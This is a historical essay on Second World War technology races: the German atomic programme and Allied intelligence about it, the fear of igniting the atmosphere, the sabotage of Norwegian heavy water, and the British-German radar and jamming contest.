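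In the same month, the Germans were moving away from building a bomb. Their physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, thought a bomb would take three or four years, by which time the war would be over. Raw materials and workers were scarce and were needed for other weapons. The Germans also thought the Americans were very unlikely to succeed. Germany continued modest research into reactors but built no factories for making bombs.

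The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. The British could track Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, much more easily than they would have expected if he were running a secret weapons programme, and they saw no sign of large factories. In January 1944 Groves wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, Britain's senior officer in Washington, that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely but could not "afford to accept it as a final conclusion".

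Secretary of War Henry Stimson's statements to members of Congress show the change of mind. In February 1944 he said that the Americans were probably in a race with the enemy. By June he said that they *had been* in a serious race during the early part of the work. In November, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded from captured papers and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves wanted complete certainty, which he got in the spring of 1945 when the Allies seized the German scientists and their equipment.

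The Americans spent 51% of the project's total cost in 1944, after the British had judged that Germany was not a serious competitor. Part of that money went to finishing factories already under construction, so the spending does not prove that anybody ignored the evidence. But fear of a German bomb cannot explain most of it unless one accepts Groves's standard of proof. He wanted proof that something did not exist, which almost no intelligence report could have given him.

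By then there were other reasons to continue. The bomb might shorten the war with Japan. The Deutsches Historisches Museum's *The Race for the Atomic Bomb* notes that a first, tentative American discussion of targets in 1943 included Berlin and Mannheim-Ludwigshafen, while serious discussion of Japanese cities began only in April 1945. Some officials also wanted to impress the Soviet Union. The money spent became another reason. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

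Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, was the only scientist to leave when it became clear that there was no race with Germany. He later said that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". Historians have suggested that he also had other reasons for leaving. His colleagues had much the same information by the end of 1944, and many had also joined because they believed they were racing Germany, yet they stayed. A project that starts because people believe they are in a race can apparently continue after they stop believing it.

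The lack of information about Germany almost started a second weapons programme. After Fermi's success in December 1942, the Americans realised that a reactor produces highly radioactive material that could poison an enemy's food. They wrongly feared that the Germans had been running a reactor for years. By mid-1943 some leading scientists were frightened enough to work out which radioactive substances would do the most harm inside the body and how best to spread them. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack.

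The "missile gap", the imaginary Soviet lead that Emery-Xu and colleagues use as an example, was a similar case on a much larger scale. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, a panel of advisers warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In fact he had decided in 1958 not to build many of these early missiles. ACDIS's *Nuclear Fallout and US Weapons Policy, 1940-1964*, from an arms control programme at the University of Illinois, blames military analysts for distorting secret data until American superiority looked like weakness. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at RAND, wrote decades later that he and his colleagues had been "countering an illusory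 threat". The Americans kept building missiles even after they discovered their mistake, several years before the Soviet Union began its own build-up.

American intelligence underestimated Soviet progress toward a first atomic bomb, which it did not expect before 1953. The two false alarms therefore do not show that governments usually overestimate their rivals.

### The case for racing in 1942

Someone deciding in 1942 could not have known how the German project would turn out. German scientists had discovered fission, and their government had organised a secret project before the Americans had a committee. Germany had captured the world's main source of heavy water, a rare form of water useful in reactors. By July 1940, its physicists had worked out that plutonium might make a bomb. In April 1942 they built an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months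 before the Americans did. German industry was also capable of large projects. Ord notes that Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project.

One of the two possible mistakes was also much worse than the other. If the Americans built a bomb and Germany did not, they would have wasted money and brought a terrible weapon into the world early, but if only Germany built one, Hitler might have won the war. Frisch and Peierls told the British government in 1940 that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb, and that the best answer would be a threat to reply with the same weapon. So even a modest chance of a German bomb could justify a large effort. Einstein came to regret his letter, saying in 1947 that he "would have done nothing" had he known when he signed it that the Germans would fail.

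This is a good defence of the decision to start, but a weaker one of how little the Allies did to check on the German project. Ord finds it puzzling that Britain and the United States spied so little on a project they feared so much, even while they were sending men to sabotage its heavy water. Groves did not appoint a group to study the German work until late 1943, more than a year after Compton's warning.

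Better information might not have slowed the race, though. Before 1942, the Americans would have learned that the German project had a head start, and they probably would have hurried more. Ord thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their own work if they had learned how much the Americans were about to spend, so American secrecy helped keep Germany out of the race. It would have helped if the Americans had known in 1943 that Germany had dropped out, as long as the Germans learned nothing in return.

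### Why only one of five programmes succeeded

Five of the war's major powers were interested in fission, and all five set up an official project. Only the United States finished a bomb before the war ended.

| Country | Official commitment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Small from 1939, very large from 1942 | Used two bombs in August 1945 |
| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | Led on theory in 1941, lacked the industry to build a bomb in wartime, and sent its scientists to Los Alamos in 1943 |
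| Germany | Moderate from 1939 | Gave the work lower priority in 1942 and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction |
| Soviet Union | Official project from 1939, cut back in 1941 | Resumed in 1943 with about 20 scientists, and tested a bomb in 1949 |
| Japan | Moderate from 1941 | Had about 100 researchers and too little uranium |

War makes a government want a decisive weapon but also makes it reluctant to wait for one. The war that produced the American bomb held back the Soviet, German and Japanese programs. When Germany invaded in 1941, the Soviet Union had to defend itself with weapons it could make at once, and atomic research became a low priority. German leaders preferred rockets and other arms that they expected to use sooner. Japan's reasons are less clear, but it was short of materials and had little to spare for a bomb that might be years away.

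The United States could wait for the bomb because nobody was bombing its factories and its economy was enormous. The Manhattan Project cost as much as nine days of American war spending. For Germany or the Soviet Union, a similar project would have meant fewer tanks and aircraft in battles that they might lose. The effect of military rivalry on a slow and expensive technology therefore seems to depend on how secure the country already is, because extreme danger can make a state abandon research that would save it later.

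Five cases are too few to establish this firmly, and the programmes differed in other ways. The Nazis drove out many of Germany's best physicists, some of whom then worked for the Allies. German and Soviet scientists also made technical mistakes. A reactor using natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons down, and German scientists wrongly measured graphite, the most convenient one, as unsuitable. They never learned of their mistake and relied on heavy water instead. Soviet physicists assumed that uranium had to be mixed evenly with the slowing material, and concluded that reactors would not work without enriched uranium. Spies corrected them in 1943. Even with generous budgets, Germany and the Soviet Union might not have built a bomb before the end of the war.

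### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer led a meeting of physicists in Berkeley, California, on how to design a bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air join together, or fuse, and release enough energy to make others fuse. If so, a single test could start a fire that spread around the planet and killed everybody.

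Oppenheimer took the danger seriously enough to go by train to see Compton, his superior and an expert on how very hot gases cool. Compton later wrote that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending humanity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, his enmity was below 1, because he thought a disaster was worse than a rival's victory. But he wrote this after the war had been won, and in the summer of 1942 he was also demanding that the project go faster because of the Germans.

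Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how the physicists tackled the problem. Hans Bethe, who became the head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that a bomb would not produce enough heat or pressure to start the reaction. Rough calculations of this kind satisfied Teller and the others that the danger was not real. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946, a year after the first test. It compares two rates:

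safety factor = rate at which the hot air loses energy ÷ rate at which fusion supplies it

The fire can spread only if the safety factor falls below 1. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can form magnesium and throw off a fast helium nucleus, which heats the surrounding air. The three physicists estimated how often this would happen from the size of a nitrogen nucleus, then lowered the estimate because electrical repulsion keeps most nuclei from getting close enough to fuse. Hot electrons also give off X-rays, which carry energy away through the air. This loss was larger than the energy gained from fusion at every temperature they considered. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, however, and they left open the possibility that vastly more powerful bombs could be dangerous.

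They had no measurements of how readily nitrogen fuses. In the early 1950s the American laboratory at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure this, without telling some of the young scientists the purpose. The experiments showed that fusion was even less likely than the 1946 calculation had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first American test, without igniting the atmosphere. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) recounts that the worry returned in the 1970s after an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and that Bethe answered it again.

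German leaders heard of a similar danger. Speer recalled that Heisenberg could not say for certain whether a fission reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the Earth into "a glowing star". This fear probably had little influence on the German decision, since the shortage of time and materials is enough to explain it.

Ord credits the American physicists with checking but thinks the check was inadequate. Wartime secrecy meant that nobody outside the project reviewed the calculations, and the people who made them wanted the bomb to work. He suggests that a separate group should have had the job of arguing against the test. He also points to a later error at the same laboratory. In 1954 its scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb would yield the equivalent of 5 megatons of TNT, but they had overlooked a reaction in its lithium fuel, and the explosion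 was three times as large. Predicting a yield is a different problem from determining whether air can burn, but the error is a reason to doubt that the physicists' confidence was enough to establish that the test was safe.

Shulman and Armstrong argue that the episode tells us little about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a global catastrophe. The physicists decided early that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, so nobody had to make that choice. The more careful calculation came after the explosions, too late to protect anyone if the result had been different.

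The physicists accepted some uncertainty. Wiescher and Langanke report that Compton and Oppenheimer thought in 1942 experiments would be needed to rule out a runaway reaction, but the first test went ahead in July 1945 without those experiments. Germany had already surrendered, so fear of a German bomb was no longer a reason to hurry.

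## The sabotage of Germany's heavy water, 1942 to 1944

The Allies attacked Germany's supply of heavy water four times between November 1942 and February 1944. German physicists needed this rare form of water for a reactor. The attacks were the war's main attempt to stop a rival's atomic bomb by force. Unknown to the Allies, Germany had already decided against trying to build a bomb, so the attacks could at most prevent a working reactor.

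### What heavy water does

When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases fast neutrons. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and uranium-238 tends to absorb these neutrons without splitting, which stops the chain reaction. But according to *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a uranium-235 atom is more than 200 times as likely to split when a slow neutron hits it as a uranium-238 atom is to absorb one. This is enough to make up for the scarcity of uranium-235.

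A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water slows neutrons well, but its hydrogen absorbs too many. The hydrogen atoms in heavy water already carry an extra neutron and rarely absorb another. In *An Early History of Heavy Water*, Waltham (1998) names only two other practical moderators, beryllium and very pure graphite, and considers heavy water by far the best.

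According to the Norwegian Industrial Workers Museum's *Four high-risk operations*, the British became seriously alarmed in the spring of 1942, after experiments had shown that a heavy-water reactor could produce plutonium.

### Why Germany did not use graphite

Graphite was much easier to get than heavy water. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe tested the purest graphite that the German company Siemens made in quantity. He measured how far neutrons spread through it before it absorbed them, and used the formula

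absorption = 1 / (3 × N² × S × L²)

where N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume, S is how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, and L is the distance. The result was 9.2 millibarns, a unit for how readily an atom absorbs neutrons. Bothe then burned some graphite to find out how much of this came from impurities. The ash accounted for only 1.7 millibarns, so he attributed the other 7.5 to carbon itself. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. Even perfectly pure graphite looked hopeless.

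Reed and Ord both treat this as the mistake that made Germany depend on heavy water. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, agree that Bothe's figure for carbon was wrong, since the true value is about 3.2. Part of the error came from using too low a value for S, as Fermi's team also did. The rest came from boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons very strongly. It had escaped as vapour when Bothe burned the graphite to test it. Fermi had run the same test about two weeks earlier and also found less boron than he expected. Szilard guessed the reason, but a physicist at National Carbon, which had analysed the graphite for impurities, told him he was probably wrong.

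But Park and colleagues argue that Bothe was right to reject the graphite he had. Recalculated with modern values, its neutron absorption cross-section is 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the graphite that an American manufacturer made for Fermi's first reactor. The Americans made theirs from an unusually pure petroleum coke they had found in Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steelworks were short of coke of any kind.

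The Germans also found the boron, which weakens the usual story that they never discovered what had gone wrong. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, reported it in April 1941, and an army review acknowledged it in February 1942 but judged purer graphite practically impossible to make. Waltham, however, writes that German scientists had worked out further ways to purify graphite and that the army refused to pay for trials, which would make cost at least part of the obstacle.

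Secrecy on both sides may have helped keep the error from being corrected. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his measurement of carbon, 3.0 millibarns. Heisenberg had predicted the same value, and a published result agreeing with him would have given Bothe a strong reason to look for boron. The German army passed reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never saw Hanle's.

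Allied secrecy probably did less to keep Germany from using graphite than the shortage of materials did. Soviet scientists published the properties of graphite in an American journal in 1940, and Ord finds no sign that the countries that needed the information noticed. Even with a correct figure, Germany would still have needed better coke.

### One plant in Norway

A ton of ordinary water contains only about 150 grams of heavy water. Producers could extract it by running an electric current through the water, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Ordinary hydrogen escapes more easily than the heavy kind, so the remaining water slowly becomes richer in heavy water. By Waltham's figures, it took 2,700 litres of water and 320 megawatt-hours of electricity to get one litre containing only 10% heavy water.

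The company Norsk Hydro was already splitting water on an enormous scale at Vemork, in the mountains of southern Norway, to make hydrogen for fertiliser. The company had the cheapest hydroelectric power in Europe and the world's largest plant of this kind, according to *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995). German fertiliser factories got their hydrogen from coal, so they produced no heavy water as a by-product. In 1934 Norsk Hydro put a small unit in the cellar at Vemork to concentrate heavy water for scientists. No other plant produced it in industrial quantities.

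The first attempt to keep this heavy water from Germany was a business deal. In March 1940 a French intelligence officer obtained Norsk Hydro's whole stock of 185 kilograms and first claim on any it made later. He booked himself and his cargo on two flights, one to Amsterdam and one to Scotland, and took the one to Scotland. German aircraft forced the Amsterdam flight to land in Hamburg, where the Germans searched it. In April Germany invaded Norway and gained control of the plant.

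The Germans soon raised output from about 20 litres a year to a ton a year. Their physicists estimated that a reactor would need four or five tons, so the Germans had a new process installed at Vemork to produce enough heavy water for one reactor a year. It was still unfinished at the end of 1942. A year earlier, two German chemists had proposed building another plant in Germany, but the army decided that expanding production in Norway would be cheaper.

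### The four attacks

On 19 November 1942 two bombers left Scotland, each towing a glider carrying 17 British soldiers. The soldiers were to blow up the heavy-water plant and, if possible, the power station. Four Norwegians who had parachuted in a month earlier were waiting to guide them. Both gliders and one of the bombers crashed in bad weather, and the Germans killed all the survivors.

Nine Norwegian soldiers made the next attempt in February 1943. Employees including Jomar Brun, who managed the heavy-water unit, had sent photographs and sketches of the plant to London, according to Norsk Hydro's own history, *1943 the heroes of telemark*. The soldiers avoided a guarded bridge by crossing the gorge below it, destroyed the equipment in the cellar and escaped. Their leader, Joachim Rønneberg, later gave more credit to good intelligence and Allied support than to his men's abilities. The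 Germans repaired the plant within two months, though Njølstad and colleagues put the gap in heavy-water production at five months.

Groves wanted bombers to complete the destruction of the plant. On 16 November 1943 American aircraft dropped more than 700 bombs on Vemork, of which about 18 hit the plant. They did little damage to the heavy water unit in the cellar. One bomb struck a shelter, and many of the dead were women and children. The Norwegian government in exile, an ally, had not known about the raid and protested strongly.

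The bombing destroyed very little heavy water, but it ended production. Waltham writes that the Germans feared further raids would endanger the explosives they also made at Vemork, so they decided to move the heavy water and the equipment to Germany.

On 20 February 1944 three Norwegian saboteurs sank the *Hydro*, a lake ferry carrying 53 passengers and the stock of heavy water bound for Germany. Two smaller shipments, 120 litres in all, left in March, and the Germans sent the dismantled equipment in August.

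| Attack | Heavy water destroyed | Effect on production | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider raid, November 1942 | None | None | 41 soldiers and airmen |
| Commando raid, February 1943 | 500 kg | Stopped for five months | None |
| Bombing, November 1943 | About 60 kg | Germans ended it | 21 or 22 civilians |
| Sinking of the ferry, February 1944 | Equivalent of about 600 kg | Had already ended | 14 Norwegian civilians and 4 German soldiers |

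The figures for the amounts destroyed come from the museum. The ferry's cargo was dilute, so the table gives the amount of concentrated heavy water it contained. The museum counts 22 deaths in the bombing, but Njølstad and colleagues count 21.

### Whether the sabotage made a difference

Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* claims that the months Germany lost "may very well have prevented a German victory". That could only be true if Germany was on course to build a bomb. Mark Walker, a historian of the German programme, says Germany had already decided not to build one. Njølstad and colleagues agree, pointing out that the Germans had given up on a bomb by the autumn of 1942, before the gliders left Scotland. The sabotage therefore cannot have caused that decision.

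Even if Germany had kept trying, it would have had almost no chance of building a bomb in time. The Americans, with far greater resources, took 31 months to get from their first working reactor to their first plutonium explosion. At that speed, Germany would have needed a reactor by the autumn of 1942 to have a bomb before it surrendered in May 1945. It did not have nearly enough heavy water by then, even though nobody had yet attacked the plant.

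The museum makes the more modest claim that sabotage denied Germany the heavy water it needed to start a chain reaction before the war ended. There is good evidence for this. Brun calculated that Germany received about 2.5 tons from Vemork and might have received twice as much without the attacks. A reactor needed four or five tons, so the attacks may have left Germany with about half of what it needed instead of just enough. By the museum's figures, the Allies destroyed about 1.2 tons directly, so the stoppages would account for roughly the other half of the loss. Waltham describes German research groups in severe difficulty, with the little heavy water they had gradually absorbing ordinary water from the air.

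Other problems besides the shortage of heavy water also held the reactor back. Until early 1945 most German experiments used layers of uranium, which are less efficient than a lattice of separate pieces. Two research groups worked separately until almost the end of the war, and Allied bombing drove laboratories out of Berlin. Waltham counts no more than 70 scientists on the whole project. Njølstad and colleagues therefore treat the heavy water shortage as one of several plausible causes of the failure.

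Ord notes that when the Germans finally tried a lattice, they came very close to a chain reaction, only weeks before Allied troops arrived. Another two tons of heavy water might well have been enough. The sabotage probably kept Germany from getting a reactor working, though one that started in the last weeks of the war could not have affected the outcome.

Njølstad and colleagues also credit the attacks with ending Allied fears of a German bomb. The attacks can't have ended those fears quickly, since Groves still would not rule out a German bomb two months after the bombing.

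### Why sabotage was possible

The Allies could do so much damage because German reactor research depended on one scarce material from one known place. The American project had no such weak point. Its main reactors used graphite, and its uranium bomb did not need a reactor. It wanted heavy water as a second way to make plutonium and had four sources of it, so losing any one plant would not have stopped the project.

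Germany depended on Vemork for heavy water partly by choice. The Americans got some of theirs from a plant at Trail, in western Canada, which cost $2.8 million, or about 0.15% of the cost of the Manhattan Project. The plant began production 18 months after the Americans agreed to pay for it, and within another five months it had supplied enough heavy water for a reactor. Germany could not simply have copied it, because Trail already had a large hydrogen plant. But German chemists had suggested other methods, and a government that badly wanted a reactor could have paid for a second source before anyone attacked Vemork. Germany started to build one only after losing Vemork, and then spent a year arguing with the chemical company I. G. Farben over prices and patents. Against a more determined rival, the same raids might have gained the Allies a few months and led to a better-protected plant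 elsewhere.

The war made the decision to attack much easier. Britain and Germany had been fighting for three years, so a raid on a factory could not start a war between them. Governments that later attacked nuclear programmes in peacetime had to consider that danger. Because Germany occupied Norway, many people who lived near Vemork or worked there also wanted the Allies to win, and some helped. Nearly all the civilians who died in the attacks were Norwegians, whom the Allies were fighting to liberate.

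## Radar and radio in the Second World War

Germany had already given up on the bomb when saboteurs attacked Vemork. In radio and radar, however, Britain and Germany were both racing, and each repeatedly found ways to counter the other's latest device.

### The beams over Britain

Darkness protected bombers early in the war, but it also hid their targets. R. V. Jones, a physicist in British air intelligence, recalled in a 1986 lecture that only about a fifth of British bombs in 1941 fell within five miles of their targets. The lecture was printed in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 41* (2008). German crews over Britain had radio beams to guide them.

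The idea for Knickebein, the German air force's system for guiding bombers by radio beam, came from civil aviation. The German company Lorenz had developed a landing aid, in use at airports across Europe by 1937, that sent out two overlapping beams. A pilot heard dots on one side of the runway and dashes on the other. Where the beams overlapped, the dots filled the gaps between the dashes to make a steady tone. Knickebein used the same method over hundreds of miles. The crew flew along one beam and dropped their bombs where a second crossed it. Narrow beams need large antennas, and Knickebein's were a hundred feet high, on turntables three hundred feet across. One stood a few miles from the Dutch border, but no British agent reported it before the war.

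German bombers could pick up the beams with their ordinary landing receivers. Jones and his colleagues suspected this, and were convinced when British engineers found that the receiver from a crashed bomber was far more sensitive than landing required. According to HistoryNet, Jones told a meeting in 1940 that the Germans had made a breakthrough in bomb-aiming that could lose Britain the war. A British aircraft found one of the beams over eastern England that June. British transmitters then broadcast extra dashes on the same frequency, so that a pilot on course heard a confused signal. This jamming was already working when the heavy night raids on London began in September.

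A second system, X-Gerät, was more accurate, and a specialist unit used it to mark targets with fire for other bombers. Three beams crossed the main beam shortly before the target. The crew took the first as a warning, started a clock at the second, and pressed it again at the third, 15 kilometres further on. The target was another 5 kilometres away, so the clock released the bombs after a third of the time it had measured. This corrected for the wind without anyone having to calculate it.

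The British first heard of X-Gerät from a prisoner in March 1940, five months before the Germans used it in raids on Britain, but they jammed it badly. The German receivers filtered out every tone except the beam's own, and the British had set their jammers to the wrong tone when bombers destroyed the centre of Coventry that November. Jones told the Royal Air Force Historical Society that his report of January 1941 had shown that the jamming of these beams had been "almost entirely ineffective". The staff responsible were so angry that they got the report withdrawn for a time. Jamming improved once the British corrected the tone.

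The third system, Y-Gerät, needed only one beam. A ground station sent a signal to the bomber, which sent it back, and the delay showed how far away the bomber was. The BBC's television transmitter in north London, idle since the start of the war, happened to cover the right frequency. From February 1941 the British used it to rebroadcast the bomber's signal, which ruined the measurement.

The Blitz ended in May 1941 because most of the German bombers left for the invasion of the Soviet Union, not because of jamming. The clearest figures on jamming's effect come from spring 1942, when the Germans attacked historic English cities using a version of X-Gerät with an extra tone too high for people to hear. The British had expected this and built a jammer, but failed to use it for the first two weeks. According to Jones, the share of bombs on target fell from about 50% to 13% once they used it.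 He was judging a measure he had helped to prepare, but he had also reported the failure of the earlier one.

### Radar against submarines

Radar sends out pulses of radio waves and times the echoes. From 1940 British aircraft carried radar with a 1.7-metre wavelength that could find submarines on the surface, where they had to spend many hours recharging their batteries. It was little use for attacks at night, because it lost the submarine in the last kilometre, before the aircraft's crew could see it. In June 1942 aircraft began to attack with the Leigh Light, a powerful searchlight which they switched on when the radar lost contact, leaving the submarine too little time to dive.

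Germany answered within months with Metox, a receiver that warned a submarine when radar was searching for it. The submarine could detect the aircraft first because the radar pulse weakened on its way to the submarine, and the echo weakened further on its way back. At twice the distance, the pulse reaching the submarine is a quarter as strong, but the echo reaching the aircraft is a sixteenth as strong. By the end of 1942, this warning gave most crews time to dive.

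The British regained the lead with the cavity magnetron, a device for producing strong radio waves of very short wavelength. Short waves matter because of a rule that applies to every radar:

width of the beam in degrees ≈ 70 × wavelength ÷ width of the antenna

A narrow radar beam separates a small target from the waves and coastline around it. At a wavelength of 9.1 centimetres, an antenna 71 centimetres across produces a beam about 9 degrees wide. At 1.7 metres, the antenna would have to be more than 13 metres across to produce the same beam, and no patrol aircraft could carry it.

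Before 1940 nobody had a source of microwaves powerful enough for radar. John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, built one that February. It was a copper block with several cavities cut around a central hole. A magnet forced electrons in the hole to curve past the openings, which made the cavities resonate, much as a bottle does when someone blows across its mouth. The size of the cavities set the wavelength.

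In 1941, British escort ships had magnetron radar that could detect a surfaced submarine about three miles away. Aircraft began hunting submarines with it in March 1943. The Germans' Metox receivers could not pick up the radar's short waves, so submarine crews again had no warning. Germany lost about 15 submarines in April and just over 40 in May, and Admiral Karl Dönitz then withdrew his boats from the main North Atlantic convoy routes. The magnetron was only part of the reason. The Allies had also gained long-range aircraft, small aircraft carriers and more escorts, and they were reading many German signals.

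In February 1943, a month before aircraft first used the new radar against submarines, German engineers recovered a magnetron from a British bomber shot down near Rotterdam. They could have prepared for the radar, but the German navy took months to realise that aircraft were using it at sea. That summer the navy suspected that British aircraft were homing in on faint signals from its Metox receivers, a story that a captured airman had encouraged, and it ordered crews to turn them off. Naxos, a receiver for the new radar's shorter waves, arrived in the autumn, but its early versions had a short range and gave little warning.

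### Window

British scientists had a simple way to blind German radar with strips of foil. A strip reflects radio waves most strongly when it is half a wavelength long, because the wave then drives the largest current along it. The radars that guided German guns and night fighters used wavelengths of 50 to 60 centimetres, so strips a little under 30 centimetres long would work against them all. A bundle of these strips, which the British called "Window", produced an echo like a bomber's and drifted slowly to the ground.

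The British chiefs of staff approved Window in April 1942. They changed their minds after Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that German bombers could use it to blind British night fighters. That October an intelligence report said the Germans certainly understood the principle, which removed much of the reason for secrecy, but the chiefs still waited. When officials finally recommended using Window in April 1943, they found that the factories had made too little foil and cut it to the wrong size. The chiefs then postponed its use again until after the invasion of Sicily.

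Between 1 April and 14 July 1943 Britain lost 858 bombers, and Germany lost 27. Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, estimated that Window, the foil dropped to confuse radar, would have saved about 230 British bombers and 16 German ones. Churchill took responsibility for the decision to use it, and British bombers first dropped the foil on the night of 24 July, about fifteen months after the original approval. The Germans had tested the same idea and had also held it back for fear of being copied.

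On that first night the British sent 791 bombers to Hamburg and lost 12. Searchlights swept the sky aimlessly, and German controllers could not direct their fighters. At the 6.1% loss rate of earlier heavy raids on Hamburg, the British would have lost 48 bombers, so Window saved about 36. A British estimate that used the same loss rate wrongly put the saving at 78. Four raids in ten days killed more than 30,000 people. Repeated attacks usually made a city's defences so dangerous that bombers had to go elsewhere, but Window kept losses low enough for the British to return until they had destroyed much of Hamburg.

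The Germans had begun to adapt by the second raid, three nights after the first. Their controllers stopped guiding individual fighters by radar and broadcast a running commentary on where the mass of bombers was heading. Pilots then searched by eye. In a method known as "Wild Boar", they spotted bombers over the target against the fires and searchlights. *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of the Government of Canada's official history of the air war, quotes a German radar operator on his first such battle, over Berlin that August. He said that his crew saw about twenty bombers in a short time and that radar had nothing to do with their success. In three attacks on Berlin in August and early September, the British lost 7.2% of the aircraft they sent.

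| British attacks on Germany | Share of bombers lost |
|---|---|
| Battle of the Ruhr, March to July 1943 | 4.7% |
| First Hamburg raid with Window, 24 July | 1.5% |
| Fourth Hamburg raid, 2 August | 4.0% |
| All major raids, 24 July to mid-November | 4.1% |
| All major raids, mid-November to March 1944 | 5.2% |
| Nuremberg, 30 March 1944 | 11.9% |

The figures do not isolate the effect of Window. Later raids often went deeper into Germany, which gave fighters more time to attack, and the bombers flew a long, straight route to Nuremberg in clear moonlight. Losses would probably have been higher without Window. But most of the improvement from the first night had disappeared within ten days.

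Fighting by eye was a stopgap until the Germans introduced SN-2, an airborne radar with a wavelength of over 3 metres, which short strips of foil barely affected. Its large antennas slowed the fighter down, but it let crews find bombers through the foil. It entered service in the autumn of 1943 and was common by early 1944. The British learned its wavelength only in July 1944, when a German crew landed at an English airfield by mistake. Within weeks, British bombers were dropping longer strips and jamming the radar.

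### How long the leads lasted

Some of these dates are approximate, because a new device usually reached a few crews long before it reached them all.

| Advance | First use | Reply | Date of reply | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knickebein | June 1940 | Jamming | By September 1940 | About 3 |
| X-Gerät | August 1940 | Effective jamming | After January 1941 | More than 5 |
| Y-Gerät | Late 1940 | False distance signals | February 1941 | About 3 |
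| X-Gerät with inaudible tone | April 1942 | Matching jammer | May 1942 | Less than 1 |
| Leigh Light with 1.7-metre radar | June 1942 | Metox | August to December 1942 | 2 to 6 |
| Magnetron radar in aircraft hunting submarines | March 1943 | Naxos, a partial answer | Autumn 1943 | 6 or more |
| Window | July 1943 | Running commentary | July 1943 | Less than 1 |
| Window | July 1943 | SN-2 in wide use | Early 1944 | About 6 |
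| SN-2 | Autumn 1943 | Longer foil and jamming | July 1944 | About 10 |
| Magnetron radar on ships | 1941 | Germany's own magnetron radar | Spring 1945 | About 48 |

War made these steps faster. Two Soviet engineers had built a cavity magnetron in the 1930s and published their work in 1940, but nobody turned it into a weapon. Randall and Boot were working for the British navy, and its ships had magnetron radar little more than a year after their first success. In 1941 Canadian engineers built a ship's radar in under two months from parts of existing sets. It was unreliable and not very good at finding submarines, but the navy ordered it anyway. Peacetime airlines would also have wanted better navigation, and were already getting it from the Lorenz system, but without an enemy learning to jam their equipment, they would have had no reason to replace it every few months.

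Rivalry also shortened the time for which each advance gave an advantage. Every advance in the table except the magnetron drew some response within a year, and several drew one within weeks. A commander with a new device could expect to use it fully for perhaps one season. However, the table leaves out advances that nobody answered, so it makes leads look shorter than they were on average.

The fear of being copied also kept Window out of use while thousands of airmen died. Here rivalry delayed a ready technology on both sides at once. The case offers no evidence on whether rivalry makes developers accept catastrophic risks, because a faulty radar endangered only the people relying on it.

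### Luttwak's paradox

The strategist Edward Luttwak argues in *Strategy*, first published in 1987, that leads in war disappear because success provokes the reaction that undoes it. A good road is better than a bad one in peacetime, but in war the bad road may be the better choice because the enemy expects an attack along the good one and defends it. *The Paradoxes of War*, Reason's review of the book, explains that Luttwak finds the same logic in technical innovation, where ordinary planning fails because an opponent is working against the plan. Defense.info's *The Logic of War and Peace* summarises the sequence as action, reaction, culmination, overextension and reversal. Luttwak also applies this logic to countries, and Claremont Review of Books' *China and Strategic Paradox* quotes his claim that a state that grows too strong drives others into alliances against it.

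Much of the radar war fits this pattern. British aircraft had carried the 1.7-metre radar for well over a year before Germany fitted Metox, and the Germans acted only once the searchlight had made the radar deadly at night. Window worked so well that the Germans had to abandon their rigid control system, and the looser one that replaced it became very effective. A successful device could also become a liability. British bombers used a magnetron radar called H2S to see the ground, and German night fighters fitted with Naxos followed its signals to the bombers. Bombers were easier to find the more their crews left H2S on.

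The magnetron is the hardest case for Luttwak. It provoked a strong reaction, but Germany lacked the factories and the time to respond effectively. Even with a captured example to study, the Germans needed another two years to put their own magnetron radar into service, and they used about 25 sets before the war ended. The delay was partly because Germany had neglected short-wave research early in the war, when its leaders expected to win quickly. By the time its engineers understood 9-centimetre radar, the Allies were introducing 3-centimetre sets.

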